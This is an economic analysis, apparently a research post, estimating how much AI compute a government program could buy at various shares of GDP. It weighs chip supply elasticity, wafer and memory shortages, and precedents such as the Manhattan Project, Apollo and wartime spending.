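The estimates of how much compute each share of GDP would buy assume fixed prices, and they are too high because chipmakers in 2026 could not fill the orders they already had. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) found that rental prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price has risen about 30% this year. A large new buyer would push prices up further. This would probably reduce the number of chips that a program costing 1% of GDP could buy by less than a fifth, but it could reduce the number for a program on the scale of a world war by more than half.

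### A model of the price effect

Suppose chip output *Q* is proportional to the price *P* raised to a power *e*:

Q = kP^e

Here *k* is a constant and *e* is the supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. Total spending *S* is price times quantity:

S = PQ = kP^(1+e)

The price is therefore proportional to S^(1/(1+e)). The quantity is spending divided by price, so it is proportional to S^(e/(1+e)). The table shows the effect of a hundredfold rise in spending.

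| Supply elasticity | Price rises | Chip output rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 3.2 times | 32 times |

In this model, *S* is total spending by all buyers, including the state. Raising a program from 0.4% of GDP to 40% multiplies its budget by 100 but total spending by much less, because companies already spend about $1 trillion a year on AI worldwide, or 3% of US GDP. The next table adds a state program to that $1 trillion. It assumes other buyers keep spending the same number of dollars, so they get fewer chips as prices rise.

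**Chips the program gets, as a percentage of what it would get at fixed prices**

| Program's share of US GDP | Output cannot grow (e = 0) | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 88% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| 1% | 75% | 83% | 87% | 93% |
| 2% | 61% | 72% | 78% | 88% |
| 10% | 23% | 38% | 48% | 70% |
| 40% | 7% | 17% | 27% | 52% |

A program as large as the Manhattan Project would lose little compute even if chipmakers could not increase production, because it could outbid other buyers for existing chips. A program costing 40% of GDP could not get nearly enough chips this way, so the compute it bought would depend heavily on *e*.

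### How quickly supply responds to price

Published estimates of *e* for AI chips are hard to find, but the memory market gives a rough idea of the short-run value. Revenue at SK Hynix, which makes little except memory, rose 328% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). If the company shipped 25% more memory, its average price rose to 3.4 times the earlier level and *e* was about 0.2. If it shipped 50% more, *e* was about 0.4. Some of the price rise comes from a shift toward more expensive types of memory, which makes *e* look too low. But some of the extra output would have come anyway from plants SK Hynix had already planned, which makes *e* look too high.

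*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that carmakers lost hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue in 2021 and 2022 for lack of chips, yet the shortage lasted because new capacity to make chips takes years to build.

Supply responds much more over several years, because chipmakers can copy a working factory at roughly the same cost, although equipment and trained staff become more expensive if everyone expands at once. A long-run elasticity between 1 and 3 seems reasonable, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement. For a program that buys chips over three years, a sensible range is 0.5 to 1.

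### Which limit binds first

An AI chip needs three main inputs. A factory makes the processor on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Another producer stacks memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the two. In 2026, wafers were in shortest supply, followed by memory.

Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Nearly all new AI chips are moving to its 3-nanometer process, which is also used for phones and laptops. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of this process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TechNode (2026) reports that TSMC had raised output to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter but still could not meet demand. It also reports that TSMC planned to raise prices by up to 15%.

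This shortage arrived sooner than some forecasters expected. In April 2025, Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chips for the next three years, because AI used so little of TSMC's advanced capacity. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. But that figure includes older processes, so it doesn't show how little spare capacity there was on the 3-nanometer process, which everyone was about to adopt.

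**Advanced packaging.** In 2025 the same four designers used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, so packaging was a tighter limit than wafers. Because packaging plants are relatively simple, TSMC could expand capacity quickly, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026, and expects the shortfall to shrink from about 20% of demand to 10% by the end of the year.

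SK Hynix puts demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about twice the supply, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), and Samsung has already sold all the HBM4, the newest generation, that it will make in 2027. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that SK Hynix expects the wider memory shortage to last through the decade. Talk of a long shortage benefits memory makers by encouraging customers to sign contracts early, but for now their sales figures support their claims.

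Production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to expand because each bit takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, and nearly four times as much with HBM4. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that it is now about as profitable as HBM, so manufacturers have little reason to switch to making HBM unless buyers pay more for it.

**Factory construction.** Wafer and memory production both need cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold the equipment. Chiam and colleagues expect a lack of cleanroom space to keep TSMC short of capacity until about 2028. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way. Its second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced 3-nanometer factory in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028. The memory maker SK Hynix will not open one of its new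 plants until 2030. Wafers are therefore likely to be the main limit on compute until about 2028, and memory may be the main limit after that.

**Power connections.** Data centers are faster to build than chip factories. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, although 16 months is usually considered very fast. A state program could get some of its power from projects that private companies had to delay for lack of chips. With *e* at 0.5, a program costing 1% of GDP raises world chip output by only about 10%, so total power demand rises by about as much. The state would still have to get that power to its own sites.

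**Skilled labor** is the limit with the least evidence. Davidson found that TSMC's workforce grew only 8% a year from 2009 to 2020, and doubted that output could grow 30% a year for long without faster hiring. A government can pay for training, but the new engineers would probably arrive too late to help a three-year program much.

### Davidson's estimate and what happened

Davidson included these limits in his *Takeoff speeds report*. He guessed that the world's chip output could grow at a continuously compounded rate of 22% a year, equal to 25% over a full year, once governments and companies grasped how valuable AI could be and willingness to pay no longer limited growth.

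He got this rate by averaging three rough ranges: 15% to 30% from TSMC's revenue growth, 20% to 30% from wartime munitions output, and 10% to 25% from the time needed to build a chip factory. US munitions output had grown by as much as 80% a year, but he discounted this because wartime governments could convert existing factories, which would not work for advanced chips. He said he would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%.

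Davidson left out price rises, so his figure describes the number of chips, not the money spent on them. If a 25% increase in output had to come entirely from higher prices, and the supply elasticity *e* was 0.5, prices would rise 56% and spending would almost double.

AI chip production has grown much faster than he guessed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was installed that year as in 2024. Part of this increase came from better chips. Dividing 2.7 by the 1.35x annual improvement that Dean uses leaves about 2x growth in the physical quantity of chips.

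But Davidson's forecast covered all chips, and much of the growth in AI chips came from capacity that had served other products. He warned that this growth would slow once AI took most of the industry's output. TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity is growing far more slowly than AI chip production. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* (2026) reports a planned increase from 150,000 to 180,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. If AI takes 86% of those wafers in 2027, few will be left to divert from other products. Dean also expected wafer limits to slow growth in chip production to about 25% a year after 2027. Davidson's guess was therefore far too low for 2025, but could be about right for the end of the decade.

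Davidson's other limit was that one training run could use at most a tenth of the world's computing in a year. No run has come close. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, and Grok 4 used a thousandth of that, though it trained when there were fewer chips. He thought it might take two or three years to raise a run's share tenfold, because of the engineering needed to make so many chips work together.

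OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, and a four-month run at his limit would need 30%. Unless one company grows much larger, a government is the most likely organization to assemble that much.

### What a state can do that a buyer cannot

A government can get chips without outbidding anyone. Most of its powers only move chips from one user to another.

The US government can demand that companies fill its orders first. US agencies used the Defense Production Act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, according to Berg and Ho. The government could require Nvidia, an American company, to give it priority. It has less power over the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of the processors and memory, and would need those countries' governments to cooperate.

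The government could also take chips that companies have already installed. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Meta about 2.3 million. Together that is about a fifth of the 38 million that 0.4% of GDP would buy over three years at fixed prices, and the government could have them within weeks.

A price cap would let the government buy chips at the old price. Other buyers would then want more chips than were available, so the government would have to ration them, as it rationed materials in the Second World War. A cap would also make new factories less profitable, so it could reduce supply in later years.

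Cutting suppliers' margins has the same drawback. In the model, suppliers' costs are e/(1+e) of their revenue and the rest is surplus. At *e* = 0.5, a state that paid each supplier only its cost could get the same chips for a third of the money. TSMC's actual gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). But TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on new plant and equipment in 2026, about a third of its sales at the third-quarter rate, and a government that took the whole margin would take the money that pays for this expansion.

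Moving factory capacity from phones to AI adds few AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that giving AI a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin chips. If each is as fast as six H100s, as Dean projected, that is about 4 million H100-equivalents. These chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A 25% cut in shipments of phones and other consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand in bits. But HBM takes three times the wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand.

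To get many more chips, the state has to help build factories. Suppliers hold back from building them partly because they fear a glut. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the risk that customers order twice as many chips as they need during a shortage and cancel later, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity in memory. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years into the AI boom.

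A government could promise to buy the output for ten years, or pay for the factory itself. Either would raise *e*, though few of the extra chips would arrive before 2028. The effect may also be smaller than it looks, because private buyers already make such promises. Samsung has long-term contracts with ten large customers covering 60% to 70% of its capacity, according to CNews.

### The rest of the budget

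Even after the chips arrive, only some of them work on the largest training run. Dean projected how a leading company would divide its computing at the end of 2027:

| Use | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% |
| Generating training data | 20% |
| Training runs | 20% |
| Serving customers | 20% |
| Running AI systems that do research | 5% to 10% |

A state project without customers could raise the share for training runs to about 25%. But that 25% would cover all runs, and OpenAI's final runs took only about 10% of its research computing in 2024. A reasonable compromise is 15% for the largest run.

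In the fixed-price estimates, half the budget buys chips and the other half pays for servers, buildings, power and ordinary staff. A secret program would also need guarded sites, vetted employees and computers isolated from outside networks. Some money would go to failed designs, as in the Manhattan Project. No public budget shows what the extra security and waste would cost for AI. The calculation below sets aside a tenth of the budget for each and spends half of the remainder on chips, which is 40% of the total.

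### A worked budget

The program spends 1% of GDP a year for three years, starting in 2027. It pays market prices and uses none of the state's special powers. This estimate assumes that the supply elasticity is 0.5 and that price-performance would improve 45% a year without the program. It uses 30% utilization because the 40% in the fixed-price estimates is optimistic.

| Step | Factor | Running result |
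|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | – | $326 billion |
| Part spent on chips | × 0.4 | $130 billion |
| Higher chip prices | ÷ 1.21 | $108 billion at the old prices |
| Speed per dollar | × 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s | 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Three years of purchases | × 4.55 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s |
| 15% of a year's computing | × 4.73 million seconds | 5.9 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Utilization | × 0.3 | 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP |

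The largest run gets 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, a little over a quarter of the 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP that the same share of GDP would buy if prices stayed fixed and every chip worked on one run. Higher prices account for a small part of the difference, cutting the total by 17%, while reserving compute for experiments and other work cuts it by 45%.

The number of chips is plausible. The first year's purchases equal about 14 million H100s, just under a quarter of the 60 million that Dean projected the world would produce in 2027. The run also stays within Davidson's limit, since using a quarter of the world's new chips for 15% of a year takes only about 4% of the computing that all the new chips could do in that year.

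Prices matter far more at the wartime share. Under the same assumptions, 40% of GDP pays for a run of about 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, only eight times as large as the run that 1% would buy. The model is least reliable at this share, because total spending on AI would have to rise fourteenfold almost at once. The Manhattan Project's share, 0.4% of GDP, pays for a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Raising the share a hundredfold, from 0.4% to 40%, therefore makes the largest run only about 19 times as large, an increase that would take less than two years at the recent rate of growth.

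## Which precedent fits a state AI program

A government program to build advanced AI could be compared to a secret weapons project like the Manhattan Project, a public race like Apollo, shared infrastructure like the interstates, or a branch of national defense. Depending on the precedent, the spending ceiling ranges from under 1% of GDP to about 40%. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem, because a new case belongs to many groups of past cases and each group gives a different forecast. Better spending data wouldn't resolve the disagreement over which cases to count.

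Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness lists precedents from 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and Apollo to over 100% for British wartime borrowing, a range wide enough to support almost any figure. A forecaster learns more by asking why governments spent the money in each case and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

### Why energy research never got Apollo's share

In 2009, some members of Congress wanted a crash program in energy research modeled on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The Congressional Research Service compared the three and found that energy research differed from the other two in three ways that mattered for funding.

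The first difference between energy research and the Manhattan and Apollo programs was the threat behind them. Germany might have built an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union was ahead in space. Most Americans didn't know about the Manhattan Project, but politicians could count on public support for the war. The energy threat was mainly economic, and climate change was gradual.

Energy research also lacked a single goal. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and Apollo had to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back. Energy programs tried to diversify fuel sources, produce technology that would sell, and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

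The government was the customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither had to make a profit, but energy technology had to sell to private buyers, who could refuse it if it cost too much.

The New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence, a bill from that year, illustrates the problem with goals. It had seven separate targets, including cheap alternative vehicles, efficient buildings, biofuel and a working fusion reactor. The House rejected it 256 to 172.

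The Congressional Research Service compared only the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research. The table applies the same criteria to more cases and adds a criterion, whether private firms were already paying.

| Case | Peak share of GDP | Duration | Threat | Goal | Customer | Private firms already paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 5 years | German bomb | One | State | No |
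| Apollo | 0.4% to 0.5% | 14 years | Soviet lead in space | One | State | No |
| Energy research | 0.1% | 35 years to 2008 | Oil prices and supply | Several | Market | Partly |
| Interstates | 0.5% | About 40 years | None pressing | One network | Drivers | No, but public toll-road authorities were |
| All federal research | About 2% | Since the 1940s | Soviet Union | Many | Mostly state | Yes |
| US nuclear forces | 2% to 3% | Over 40 years | Soviet Union | Deterrence, with no end point | State | No |
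| Cold War defense | 14% | Over 40 years | Soviet Union | Many | State | No |
| Second World War | About 40% | 4 years | War | Victory | State | No |
| State AI program | Unknown | Unknown | China | Unclear | State and market | Yes, about 1% of GDP |

The criteria explain energy's low share better than the other shares in the table. The interstates served the public and weren't a response to an enemy, yet their share of GDP was about the same as Apollo's. The Manhattan Project and the whole war effort had the same enemy and the same customer, but the war effort's share was a hundred times larger because fighting a war takes far more resources than building a bomb.

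A state AI program falls between Apollo and energy research. It has a rival and a military use, but no agreed goal. "Acquire AGI" is harder to check than a Moon landing, because experts would argue over whether a system qualified. AI also has to satisfy private customers, but they are already buying it, whereas they were not already buying most new energy technology.

### Under 1%: single technology programs

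The case for a low ceiling is that three very different programs peaked at almost the same share of GDP: a secret wartime project, a public race and a civilian construction program. The peak share therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particular kind of politics.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both got roughly the money they asked for, so their peak shares of GDP reflect what they needed, which may be much less than the country could have afforded.

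A defender of the low ceiling can reply that legislatures have rarely paid more for one technology, whatever the need. Levin and Maas cite the F-35 fighter, which was expected to cost about $16 billion a year over 60 years, a fifth of the $80 billion a year they calculated for a Manhattan-scale project. The International Space Station cost $11 billion to $15 billion a year for a decade. If Congress had been willing to pay several percent of GDP for one technology, the leaders of some program in the past eighty years would probably have asked for it.

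The main exceptions are nuclear forces, at 2% to 3% of GDP, and military aircraft in the Second World War, at roughly 5% to 7%. In both cases the government kept buying hardware in large quantities because more of it seemed useful. AI chips are similar because a developer with a large cluster can nearly always use a larger one, whereas the race to the Moon ends with a landing.

AI research can also use money more easily than it once could. Levin and Maas define a research problem's "surface area" as how many parts of it people can work on at the same time. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what people would now call AGI, but the science was too immature for money to help much. Developers today can spend money on larger training runs, although nobody knows how large a run AGI would take.

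The reply is therefore convincing for a project with a fixed end point, such as one cluster or one model, but weaker for a program that would keep buying chips as long as its rival did. A ceiling below 1% of GDP can cover only the state's own purchases, because private AI spending in the United States has probably passed that level already.

### About 2%: all federal research

At the height of the Cold War, the federal government spent about 2% of GDP on all research, including missiles and the Moon program, so spending the same share on AI alone looks generous.

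However, the 2% is the sum of thousands of separate decisions, not a limit anyone chose. An AI program would buy equipment in large quantities, and little of the 2% was spent that way. Spending on nuclear forces, at 2% to 3% of GDP, is the better precedent for such purchases.

### 5% to 10%: sustained defense

Cold War defense spending, which averaged more than 9% of GDP from 1955 to 1965, is the best evidence that a democracy can keep up very high spending without fighting a large war.

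But only about 3.5% of GDP went to weapons, construction and military research. An AI program could reach 5% only if leaders expected it to do much of the armed forces' work and could therefore move money from troops and weapons to computing. Even then, the whole US defense budget, now below 3% of GDP, would not cover the cost.

### 40%: total war

The wartime share measures how much of its output a rich country can redirect when it believes its survival is at stake. A forecaster who thinks AI will decide which states survive could argue that any cap on state AI spending below that share makes no sense.

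No single program got close to 40%, and a government at war would still have to feed and arm its soldiers, so the 5% to 7% that went to aircraft is a much more defensible ceiling for AI in wartime. Some commentators reject the wartime comparison itself. Epsilon Theory, for example, accepts that China is a rival but denies that there is an AI arms race or an AI war with China.

### Is precedent the wrong method?

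The rival view is that AI is an investment. Apollo earned almost nothing directly, so taxpayers had to bear its cost. AI systems can earn revenue and do work that people are now paid to do. If each extra dollar spent on chips brings in more than a dollar, investors should keep buying, and the budgets of the 1940s and 1960s are no guide to how much they will spend.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model, expresses this view mathematically. Investment buys compute and better algorithms, which automate more tasks and so raise output. Some of that output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses the investment path that maximizes people's consumption over time. The model includes costs for expanding too quickly but no political limit on spending.

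Two optional settings in *GATE* usually lower investment. One makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires. The other makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to other people, much as a company would. Real investors have the same uncertainty and incentives, and they can't borrow without limit, so the standard version of the model is better read as an estimate of what might be worth spending than as a forecast of what anyone will spend.

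### What returns would justify 10% of GDP?

Suppose a country spends a constant share of GDP on AI hardware until its purchases only replace what wears out. The total stock then equals annual spending divided by the depreciation rate. Investors need that stock to cover both depreciation and their required return:

Required earnings (share of GDP) = share invested × (required return + depreciation) / depreciation

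Wachter and Wachter assume a 15% required return and 25% depreciation. If hardware spending were 10% of GDP a year, the hardware would have to earn 10% × (15% + 25%) / 25%, or 16% of GDP a year, after running costs but before depreciation. That is $5.2 trillion at the GDP of late 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) reports an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the build-out would need $2 trillion of annual AI revenue by 2030. Earnings would be smaller than that, since Bain's figure is for revenue.

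The money might come from savings on wages. *The biggest bet in history*, a blog post that uses the same two rates, estimates that AI could help with work that earns Americans about $8.5 trillion a year, or 59% of all US wages. It assumes that AI suppliers keep a third of what their customers save. The table extends that calculation to larger investments.

| Share of GDP invested each year | Earnings needed | As a share of AI-addressable wages | Savings customers would need, as a share of those wages |
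|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 trillion | 6% | 19% |
| 2% | $1.0 trillion | 12% | 37% |
| 5% | $2.6 trillion | 31% | 92% |
| 10% | $5.2 trillion | 62% | 185% |

If AI investment reached 10% of GDP, customers would have to save more than the entire US wage bill for it to pay off, so cutting labor costs at home would not be enough. AI would have to make the economy much larger, earn a great deal abroad, or leave its suppliers with far more than a third of the gains.

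Wachter and Wachter model an economy where spending on this scale would make sense. In their most extreme scenario, AI productivity rises 2.7-fold two more times by 2030, and annual AI investment settles at about $3.2 trillion. That is 10% of 2026 GDP, but closer to 6% or 7% of GDP at the time, because the economy has grown by 58%. Investment settles at $1.2 trillion with one further jump in productivity and at $441 billion with none, which is far below the five largest companies' planned spending for 2026. Expected returns therefore support investing 10% of 2026 GDP only if the forecaster already expects an extraordinary boom.

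Wachter and Wachter also point out that in a winner-take-all race, each competitor invests as if it will win, and together they invest too much. Governments racing each other could overinvest for the same reason.

### Would the state be the one paying?

If AI promised to earn 16% of GDP a year, private investors would have a strong reason to fund it themselves. They have funded very large booms before. Fortune (2026) puts American railroad construction at nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s, slightly below other estimates, and reports three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896.

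A government's one financial advantage is cheap borrowing. If it needed a return of only 2.7%, the yield that Wachter and Wachter give for long-term inflation-protected Treasury bonds, the required earnings would fall from 16% of GDP to 11%. They could not fall below 10%, because replacing old chips alone would cost that much. The risk of failure would also remain, but taxpayers would bear it instead of shareholders.

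The government would also collect only part of the gains. If it recovered its money through federal taxes that took 17% of any extra output, AI would have to raise GDP by about 65% to cover the 11% of GDP.

Borrowing at this rate would be hard too. *America's capital crunch* (Axios, 2026) reports that federal debt passed $40 trillion in August after growing by $3 trillion in a year, while AI companies were competing for the same capital. A program costing 10% of GDP would add another $3.3 trillion a year to the debt if the government borrowed all of it.

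There is still an economic argument for public money, because companies keep little of the value their inventions create. *The biggest bet in history* cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the total benefit. A government can count the other 98% as a gain for its citizens. But the same is true of most research, and the federal government spends only 0.63% of GDP on research of all kinds.

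A state is therefore most likely to pay for what companies can't sell, above all an advantage over a military rival. Precedent is a better guide than expected returns to how much a government will spend on AI, though the reverse is true for a country's total AI spending.

### Matching the levels to scenarios

| Scenario | State spending on AI | Closest precedent | Condition that would have to hold |
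|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime race | 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP | Apollo and NASA | Leaders agree on a goal and fear that a rival will reach it first |
| Prolonged rivalry | 2% to 3% | US nuclear forces | Legislators treat AI as a permanent part of defense and fund it every year |
| Open war | Up to 5% to 7% | Wartime aircraft | Leaders think more chips will affect the outcome, and the chips still arrive |

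**Peacetime race.** Rivalry alone has not yet produced spending on this scale. The Hamiltonian Journal cites a Chinese state fund of 1 trillion yuan for frontier technology as evidence of Beijing's commitment. Over its twenty-year life, the fund averages about 0.04% of China's GDP a year, although other state money adds to that. Levin and Maas expect governments to change their minds suddenly if they believe that only engineering problems remain before AGI. Spending on Apollo rose more than tenfold in three years, so an AI budget could grow quickly after such a change.

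**Prolonged rivalry.** Nuclear weapons held their value for decades partly because neither side could destroy the other's arsenal in a single attack. Data centers, by contrast, are large, fixed and easy to find. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario called Threat of Sabotage, in which countries slow each other's AI projects by attacking them or threatening to. If a rival could keep disabling the largest clusters, legislators would have less reason to pay for new ones every year. A ceiling of 2% to 3% therefore also depends on whether the government can protect the data centers it builds.

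An open war would let a government spend more on AI but could cut off its supply of chips. Berg and Ho warn that Nvidia might be unable to deliver the hardware for a national project if the war were over Taiwan, and replacement factories would take years to build. At first, a government would gain more by taking over chips already in the country, which would cost far less than 5% of GDP. Wartime levels of spending would be realistic only if the war lasted long enough for new factories to open, or if it left Taiwan's factories running.

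Barnett and Scher prefer an international halt to frontier AI development. Under a halt, governments would pay to monitor chips instead of buying them, so none of the three levels would apply.
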